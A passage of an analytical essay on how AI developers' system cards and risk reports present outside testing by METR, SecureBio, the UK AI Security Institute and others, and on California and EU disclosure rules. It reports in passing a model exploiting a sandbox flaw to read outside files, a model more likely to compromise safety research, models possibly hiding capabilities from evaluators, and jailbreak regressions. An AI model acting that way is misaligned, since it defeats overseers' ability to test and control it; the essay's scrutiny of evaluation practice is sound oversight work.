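| Outsiders in the risk conclusion | METR, on AI research only | None for GPT-6.2 |
| Notice of in-house testing | One general statement on page 13 | Phrases such as "our evaluations" |

Anthropic's statement on page 13 is honest and easy to understand, but it is often far from the claims it covers, as the single boxed disclaimer that the supplement industry wants would be.

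### What "external" can mean

In its Fable 5.1 summary, Anthropic uses "external", "third-party" and "partner" for outsiders in different roles. METR, for example, ran tests. Anthropic also calls the model its most robust to date on an "external" benchmark for prompt injection. Because "external" describes the benchmark, readers can't tell from the word who ran it. The summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 had the same ambiguity.

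Anthropic says that it generally takes rival models' scores from their developers' publications or from public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself. A chart with three bars could therefore combine a score reported by Anthropic, one reported by a competitor and one measured by a leaderboard operator. A reader who knows that Anthropic produced the first score might assume that it also produced the other two, or that a neutral party did.

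The people in a test can also lend it credibility without having checked anything. In a biology exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the Fable 5.2 card, teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The quoted passage doesn't identify the graders' employer. Even if the graders were all independent experts, they judged the teams' work, and nothing in the passage suggests that they checked Anthropic's report of the results.

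Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that "testers" found the new models communicate more clearly than the old ones. The testers could be employees, customers or independent researchers. Who they were hardly matters for a claim about writing style, but it would matter a great deal for a claim about weapons.

Anthropic also writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, meaning a way around the safeguards that it would put in its most serious class. Limited assurance uses the same negative wording, but here the developer is reporting on its own product. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard people looked, and readers have to learn that from the sections on internal and external testing 50 pages later.

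Sometimes one sentence contains both kinds of claim. Anthropic reports that during external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic adds, "We rate the incident as low severity." A reader who remembers only that external testing found a minor incident has credited the partner with Anthropic's judgement.

### Findings "consistent with this assessment"

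The Fable 5.1 summary links outside evidence to the developer's own conclusion most clearly when it discusses AI research. Anthropic judges the risk from automated AI research to be low because the model remains well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers and is speeding up internal research no faster than current trends would suggest. Anthropic then writes that METR's external testing produced findings "consistent with this assessment".

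METR could have examined the conclusion, one of the reasons for it, or something else that is consistent with all of them. If an outsider measured only how long a programming task the model could complete, a middling score would be consistent with the assessment, but the outsider would have learned nothing about how fast research inside Anthropic is moving. The reader has to turn to the section on page 40 to find out what METR did.

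Whether consistency is good evidence depends on how likely the tester was to find an inconsistency if there was one. Say that the risk is as likely to be low as not, and that a test gives a "consistent" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also does so 80% of the time when the risk isn't low, then the result raises the probability of low risk from 50% to only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

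If the test would have caught a higher risk nine times in ten, the same result raises the probability to about 90%. These numbers are invented. The same sentence in a system card would be true in both cases.

Readers may not ask whether a reviewer assessed the information itself or only checked it for consistency. In a study by Harding and colleagues, investors gave a firmly worded consistency check about as much credit as assurance on the information itself.

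Outside evidence can also count against a developer's decision. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision on the same subject for Mythos 5.2 because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

### One outside test and three claims

OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-6.2 shows how broadly an outside result can seem to apply. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determines that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, and says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet to both. The passage refers readers to the assessment further down and names no tester.

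The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out two weeks after the card. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that testers use to measure how well a model can break in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute describes the results as a sign of rapid progress in cyber capability since April.

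An outsider has therefore found strong hacking ability in GPT-6.2 Astra, which is evidence in favour of OpenAI's rating. The test provides no evidence for GPT-6.2 Sol's rating, because the institute reports no result for that model. It also provides none for the claim about safeguards, because the models' cyber safeguards were disabled during testing, and the institute warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Yet a reader who has heard that a government institute tested OpenAI's new model could easily become more confident in all three claims.

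Switching the safeguards off was the right way to run this test, because safeguards can hide what a model is capable of. A test of whether the public is safe would need to leave them on. A card that reports the result without saying the safeguards were off would overstate the danger from the public version, and a card that cites the test as evidence that the whole release is safe would understate it.

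Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) names two other conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The task was harder than the institute's earlier tests in one way, because the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. A summary that leaves out some of these conditions can make the model look more or less dangerous without saying anything false.

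Press reports already leave out some of this detail. The institute writes that the models succeeded in every "completed run", whereas Thesis9 writes that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its "attempts". These mean the same thing only if every attempt was completed. The time in Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, matches the fastest run Thesis9 reports, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Constantin does mention in the summary below the headline that the safeguards were off.

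OpenAI's quoted conclusion states a rating, but it includes none of these conditions and leaves the evidence for later. A card could say in one sentence that the institute saw GPT-6.2 Astra break into a hardened test network in every completed run, with cyber safeguards off, no defenders present and some accidental extra access. This would prevent most of the misreadings above.

### A weakness that an outsider found before launch

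The biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes its testing conditions in unusual detail in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

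The testers worked with several variants of the same model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get. One lacked the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. Another had neither the filters nor that training.

The most important finding came from the version without filters, which refused 2.1% of a set of requests for help evading the safety checks on DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models, also tested without filters, had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

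From this history, a developer could truthfully write that the model refused 2.1% of the requests, that it refused 100%, or that an outside tester confirmed a refusal rate of 100%, leaving out that the same tester had found the weakness. The last version would tell readers about the product they can buy but hide that the company's own process had let the problem through. Whether outsiders caught something is good evidence of how carefully a developer works, and so of how reliable its unchecked claims are.

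One of the GPT-6.2 highlights may refer to part of this. OpenAI writes that it adjusted both models' boundaries for refusing high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". These regressions could be a separate problem that OpenAI's own staff found, because SecureBio's finding concerned refusals in general, while jailbreaks are attempts to get round them. OpenAI doesn't say who observed the regressions, and most readers would probably assume OpenAI did.

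SecureBio reported that the version without filters answered about 61% of questions correctly on a virology test where the expert baseline was 21.6%, but that figure leaves out questions the model refused. If a model refused 40 of 100 questions and answered 61% of the others correctly, its score would be 61%, although a user would receive only about 37 correct answers. SecureBio explains this beside the results. If the score appears in a card or chart without the explanation, readers could mistake a measure of knowledge for a measure of the help available to the public.

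Confusion about versions has misled people who follow these tests closely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes an argument over whether Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both sides had real measurements, but some came from an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to outside partners in April. Anthropic now says in its cards that the results of its own evaluations come from the final version unless it states otherwise.

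Readers at launch also have little to compare the card with. SecureBio published its summary 15 days after GPT-6.2 was released, and the UK institute announced its Zero Energy results after 14 days. Most journalists and customers form their view of a new model in the first few days, when the developer's account may be the only one they can find.

### Simula's criticism of the Fable 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. A team led by Michael Riegler did the analysis for the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The team examined the documents and did not test the models.

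The team found that outsiders cannot independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or private evaluation methods, some on very large computing budgets, and some on settings that the public service doesn't offer. A well-funded tester could pay for the computing, but not for settings that Anthropic doesn't sell. When Simula published its summary, reproduction was impossible because a US government order had led Anthropic to switch off both models for all users.

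A result that the public can't reproduce may still be verified if Anthropic gives an outside tester private access and the tester repeats the measurement. Simula adds that similar practices are common in the industry and that OpenAI's and Google's cards have similar limitations. Anthropic did better than both at comparing its models with others and at disclosing contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training.

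Simula's sharpest criticism concerns a result from an outside tester. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic reported this in the card, but Simula says it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, along with declines in resistance to prompt injection and in the handling of self-harm. The team calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

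Simula's summary doesn't give the rates behind "seven times", which could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%. It also doesn't quote the headline, so readers can't check whether it was reassuring. Still, the complaint identifies a problem that a provenance label wouldn't solve. A page can correctly attribute a result to the institute while most readers take their impression from the developer's heading. Credibility spillover would then favour the developer even though the outside finding was bad, because a skimming reader would notice the heading and the respected name but miss the number.

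Simula also objects to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Anthropic revised its account of what seems to be the same safeguard. According to the card's changelog, the safeguard now makes the system fall back to one of Anthropic's Opus models and no longer differs in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards.

Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, according to the changelog, by adding a note about the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) contribution to a virology evaluation. Leaving out an outside group's contribution makes a result look less independent than it was, whereas the usual worry is that documentation overstates independence. But "contribution" is vague, and the score is still a developer claim if CAIS supplied the questions, though closer to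 a verified one if CAIS ran the test.

### What the developers can say for themselves

The companies have a decent answer to much of this criticism. Both name several of their outside testers and publish embarrassing results. Simula knew about the sevenfold rise because Anthropic reported it in the card. Anthropic also disclosed the sandbox incident, and it raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI gave the UK institute's alignment findings on GPT-6.2 their own section, which Mowshowitz discusses under the heading "Misaligned!". He also praises OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

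Readers have reason to trust the rest of a system card somewhat more when it includes unfavourable results. In the earlier calculation, three passed checks were worthless as evidence about a developer that publishes only passes. A developer that also publishes failures isn't following that rule strictly, if at all. But readers can't see how many other failures it left out, and the developer may have published a failure because the tester would have published it anyway.

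Developers can also defend themselves by pointing to the lack of time. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, on one subject, and needed a second round after OpenAI changed the model. No outsider could check every statement in 200 pages at that pace, so readers will have to rely partly on the company's own work as long as companies release models every few weeks. The lack of time explains why most claims have no outside check, but not why system cards leave those claims unmarked, since a company knows who ran each test when it writes the card.

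Some developer claims are also informative. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. An outside tester could hardly match that scale or use such realistic tasks. But OpenAI chose the tasks, and because they are internal, an outsider would need its cooperation to repeat the simulation. Readers therefore have good reason to want to know that the result is OpenAI's own.

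### The 74 claims in GPT-5's card

Marking every claim in a system card requires first deciding what counts as a claim. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues identified the claims by hand in the GPT-5 card, which OpenAI published in August 2025. They defined a claim as a statement that the system has or lacks some capability, or that OpenAI has mitigated some threat. Two annotators, one from AI safety and one from machine learning, collected the claims and agreed on them with a third expert in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks.

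The researchers found 74 claims and inferred from them 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet but had not stated as requirements. For example, a claim that better data filtering had reduced leaks of personal information implies a privacy requirement. The researchers then drew diagrams connecting a claim to its evidence and to the reasoning meant to link the two, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument.

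The evidence was very uneven. The requirement on chemical and biological capabilities had 29 supporting claims, or 39% of the total, while the requirement that GPT-5 be fair had one. Some requirements were too vague to check. One amounted to a promise to keep researching users' emotional dependence on the model, which describes OpenAI's plans, not GPT-5's behavior. Others could be understood only alongside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a separate document that sets out the danger levels.

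One good experiment can be worth more than 20 weak ones, so a count of claims doesn't measure quality. A team using a different definition would also have found a different number. Khuu and colleagues classified the requirements by type of risk and stage of development, which doesn't show how many of the 74 claims an outsider had checked.

Their method could be extended by having annotators, who already link each claim to its evidence, also record who produced the evidence, who checked it and on which version of the model. Ten hours of meetings is little time for a company that spends weeks on testing, and its own staff would already know most of the answers. Vague claims would be the hardest to label. No tester can confirm or refute a statement of intent, so labeling one "not externally checked" would be accurate but would suggest that somebody could have checked it.

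### Subjects that the cards leave to others

Much outside testing never appears in a system card, because researchers do it after release and without the company's involvement. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They interviewed developers and scored how well each source covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

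The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and more rigorously. Part of this difference comes from comparing different kinds of document. Reuel and colleagues found many of the outside papers by searching for each subject by name, and a paper about bias will naturally cover bias in more depth than a release report that has to cover many subjects. The decline in the developers' reporting is harder to explain this way.

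The mapping leaves out cooperative tests by groups such as the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, because these mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. Cards therefore tend to include outside testing on hacking, biology and deception, while outside work on bias appears elsewhere. Sustainability reports show a similar pattern when a company chooses which topics an accountant will check. A reader who sees the UK institute's name in a chapter on alignment may assume that an equally serious group checked the results on bias.

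Outsiders can't test some subjects at all. Reuel and colleagues note that only developers can report authoritatively where their training data came from, what the model cost and who did the moderation work. In the interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them. A tester with access to the model can measure how it answers questions about nurses and engineers, but can't learn from it what the company paid its data workers. Checking that would require an auditor with access to payroll records.

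## METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When an outsider's findings appear in a system card, the developer controls the rest of the document. Since October 2025, METR, the nonprofit named in several of Anthropic's cards, has also published its own reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A risk report is a long argument that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR assesses whether the argument is sound. Its role is that of the outsider in the earlier chemistry score example who judges the developer's reasoning and may not run any tests.

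### Who METR is and what Anthropic shows it

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free use of their models. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR is more financially independent than accounting firms, which are paid by the companies they audit.

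METR depends on AI companies for access. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations and marks each as "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The three with no company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download. A review of an Anthropic risk report is worth little without the company's internal documents, which aren't public.

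The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and answered further questions in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Anthropic (2025) had cut text that might help people misuse its models, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of releasing it, and asked METR whether the cuts were appropriate. METR found them justified on balance. METR still had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and conceded that its methods wouldn't work if a developer tried to game the review.

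METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", although Anthropic had called it "very low but not negligible". METR may have dropped the "very" through loose wording, but Anthropic treats "low" and "very low" as different levels. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) open their announcement with Anthropic's conclusion and then mention METR's independent review without giving its verdict. A reader who stopped there would probably guess, correctly in this case, that METR had agreed.

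### Redactions and private evidence

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR judged the redactions by how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had made five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought that one of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Readers couldn't have found that out for themselves, and it is more useful to them than only being told why text was redacted.

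But METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the other information it shared with METR privately. This is a large gap, because a company can avoid a visible redaction by leaving a fact out of the report.

METR tries to indicate where private evidence shaped its opinion. It marks some objections "Issue resolved by private correspondence" when Anthropic has satisfied it with information that isn't in the report. In other notes, METR explains that such information made an issue less serious. In one case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what the model could do. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the report's other experiments. The increased expectation of errors is negative credibility spillover, and it is sound because the same company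 ran all the experiments.

METR also rated 15 of the report's claims. It agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of them and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight. METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because of evidence from outside the report. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026).

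### The review of May 2026

Outside evidence mattered even more in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. It used AI research, the field its staff know best, as an early indicator for other fields.

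Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its automated tests of this ability, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so the survey could not establish that the risk was very low.

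Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't say.

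The follow-up could correct errors in only one direction because it included only the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, in a way that made the model look weaker. Such a selective follow-up is a problem even if nobody felt pressured, and METR saw no sign of strong pressure. METR also thought the survey's wording might lead people to understate the model's abilities, since one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

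METR's other main objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, was that AI could speed up research dramatically without the full automation Anthropic had tried to rule out. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress might become dangerously fast.

These are METR's ratings in the updated version of the review:

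| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |
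| Anthropic's reports must become more comprehensive if its confidence falls | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted Anthropic's premise and its conclusion, but not that the conclusion followed from the premise. It agreed with the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low.

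### What "METR agrees" would leave out

It would therefore be true to write "METR agrees that the risk is very low" or "METR agrees with four of five major claims". Either sentence would give readers a correct belief about Opus 4.6, but it would also suggest that Anthropic's argument had passed a check, when METR had found the evidence inadequate.

The difference matters most for the next model. When a model has just come out, or a company uses it only internally, there are no months of uneventful public use to serve as evidence, so readers have to rely more on the company's own methods. Someone who remembered only that METR had agreed would trust another staff survey more than before, although the review gives good reason to trust it less.

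METR also wrote the review in two versions and recommends the original. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it and includes the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Its summary reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and the miscount appears only in an appendix.

Both versions are accurate, and a company should correct its mistakes. But a developer that quoted only the updated version would hide that an outsider had found the mistake. A developer could hide SecureBio's role in finding the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way.

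### Developer claims inside an outsider's report

Even METR's own documents can contain developer claims. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR tested the model and had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that its measurements of the model's abilities weren't misleading. A tester can observe how a model behaves but can't easily tell whether its training taught it to hide what it can do, so METR's confidence depended partly on trusting OpenAI's answers.

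Sato, a METR staff member, said in an online comment that METR had redacted some details and specific language from the checklist, along with some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

METR's November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, made its dependence on OpenAI's claims easier to see. A table lists METR's key assumptions next to a column headed "Summarized assertion from OpenAI". One assumption is that training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make the test results misleading. The column is a good provenance label because it shows readers what rests on OpenAI's word rather than METR's own evidence, though quoting OpenAI's exact words would be better still.

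METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 relied even more on Anthropic. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites external testing by METR as "consistent with" the company's view of automated research. METR (2026) calls its work a preliminary assessment based primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, plus background on earlier models. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a small number of tests itself.

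An error in Anthropic's figures could therefore have misled METR too. The word "testing" in the card suggests a more independent check than the one METR describes. A reader who treats everything in an outsider's report as verified would similarly overestimate how much the outsider checked.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026 and describes the situation as of 15 July. Mowshowitz wrote at the time in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* makes the same point.

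METR did publish outside reviews of two of the report's chapters, the one on misalignment on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November. METR's *Updates* page shows no review of the third main subject, biological and chemical weapons, and METR did not review those sections of the February report either. The statement "METR reviewed the risk report" would be true of both reports, but it would omit that the published reviews did not cover a major subject in either one.

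Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this review is internal, but a reader skimming the table of contents might mistake it for an outside check.

The two METR reviews differ greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also had extensive private data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Here too, a summary that said only "METR agrees" would omit the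 more important finding, about the threshold.

Private access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report described AI as significantly speeding up Anthropic's research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. The public sentence fairly summarized the central estimate but left out this uncertainty, which outsiders could not have detected by reading the report.

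### More access and more redactions

Alongside that review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed researchers and saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa notes that METR did not request or receive access to the models, so the underlying measurements were still Anthropic's.

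METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

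Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. The concern about other labs is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the study was meant to measure. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell how much of the missing text is dangerous to publish and how much is only commercially valuable.

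Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, and suggests that Congress demand the full report. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, who concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. In its review, METR had said only that crossing the early warning threshold by July was plausible. Cotra's statement came later, which may explain part of the difference, but quoting either statement simply as METR's view would be careless.

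A short news summary omits more detail. Scripps News introduces *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Most of METR's team settled on a factor of about two, but for improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

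### What the companies still control

The terms of METR's work have varied with the project, and METR usually states them at the top of the document:

| Published in 2026 | Subject | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic's February report, automated research | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| May | Pilot study of four AI companies | Could withhold private information or leave the study, but not block the final report |
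| June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Had to approve the text |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1, summary for the system card | Could edit METR's draft before METR signed off |
| October | Anthropic's August report, misalignment | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November | Anthropic's August report, automated research | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |

A reviewer may soften a draft to avoid a veto, so a veto can distort the public record even if no one uses it. If it is used, readers may see only the favourable reviews. The May review is some evidence against both worries, since Anthropic let METR publish its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had also let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants companies to be able to redact reviews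 but not veto them.

The pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a rule that is harder to defend. Each participating company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of private information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers couldn't have known if a fifth company had seen an unwelcome draft and left.

METR is unusually frank in saying that its need to keep strong relationships with companies influenced both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but here the reviewer deciding which claims are weak also needs the company's future cooperation.

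METR takes no fee, which removes one reason to please Anthropic, but the company could still favour a gentler reviewer. A second reviewer with equal access would help, since a company would gain less by favouring the gentler of the two if both published. For now, outside review of these reports depends largely on what Anthropic agrees to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company's policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review.

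## What disclosure rules require companies to say about outside testing

AI companies decide whether to invite a reviewer like METR, but the law has begun to require some disclosure about outside testing. California already requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model's most serious risks, and New York will require this from January 2027. A European Union code calls for outside tests in most cases. None of the three requires a company to identify which claims in a system card an outsider checked.

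### California's transparency report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The company can put this information in its system card.

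The law doesn't define "extent". A company plainly discloses it by writing "an outside laboratory carried out one of our nine assessments", but probably not by writing "we worked with leading outside experts", which doesn't tell readers how much the outsiders did. The company doesn't have to name the tester, say which version of the model the tester had, or reveal who could edit the findings. It also doesn't have to use an outside tester, and can lawfully answer "none". The requirement covers only assessments that the company makes under its own safety framework, so the company doesn't have to disclose a test that a university runs after release.

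Anthropic's general notice about testing, on page 13 of the Fable 5.1 card, seems adequate when read with the sections it refers to. But the notice was easy to miss, and SB 53 addresses that only by requiring the company to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website.

SB 53 also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" or about how the company manages it. A true statement can therefore violate the ban if it is materially misleading. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers have to pay it.

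The ban is narrow because catastrophic risk has a strict definition. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Claims about bias, privacy or mathematical ability usually fall outside both the disclosure rule and the ban.

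### The audit that lawmakers took out

An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the lack of outside verification weakens SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. An attorney general can't tell from a model card alone whether a claim that a model refused 92% of dangerous requests is right. The state could also learn of violations from employees responsible for assessing serious risks, whom SB 53 protects when they report them.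 A whistleblower is more likely to expose a fabricated score than a card whose statements are all true but whose layout misleads.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53. They describe a design in which the state trusts companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. The law itself doesn't require anyone outside a company to test its models.

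There has been little enforcement so far. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. The accusation concerned promised safeguards, not outside testing, and no public penalty seems to have followed.

### The European code and the missing evaluator

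The European rules require more testing but less public disclosure. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them with fines a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying Code of Practice, released on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety chapter.

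A company that signs this chapter must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before placing a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The report covers "systemic" risks, roughly the European counterpart of catastrophic risks. Appendix 3.5 also requires the company to have independent external evaluators test the model.

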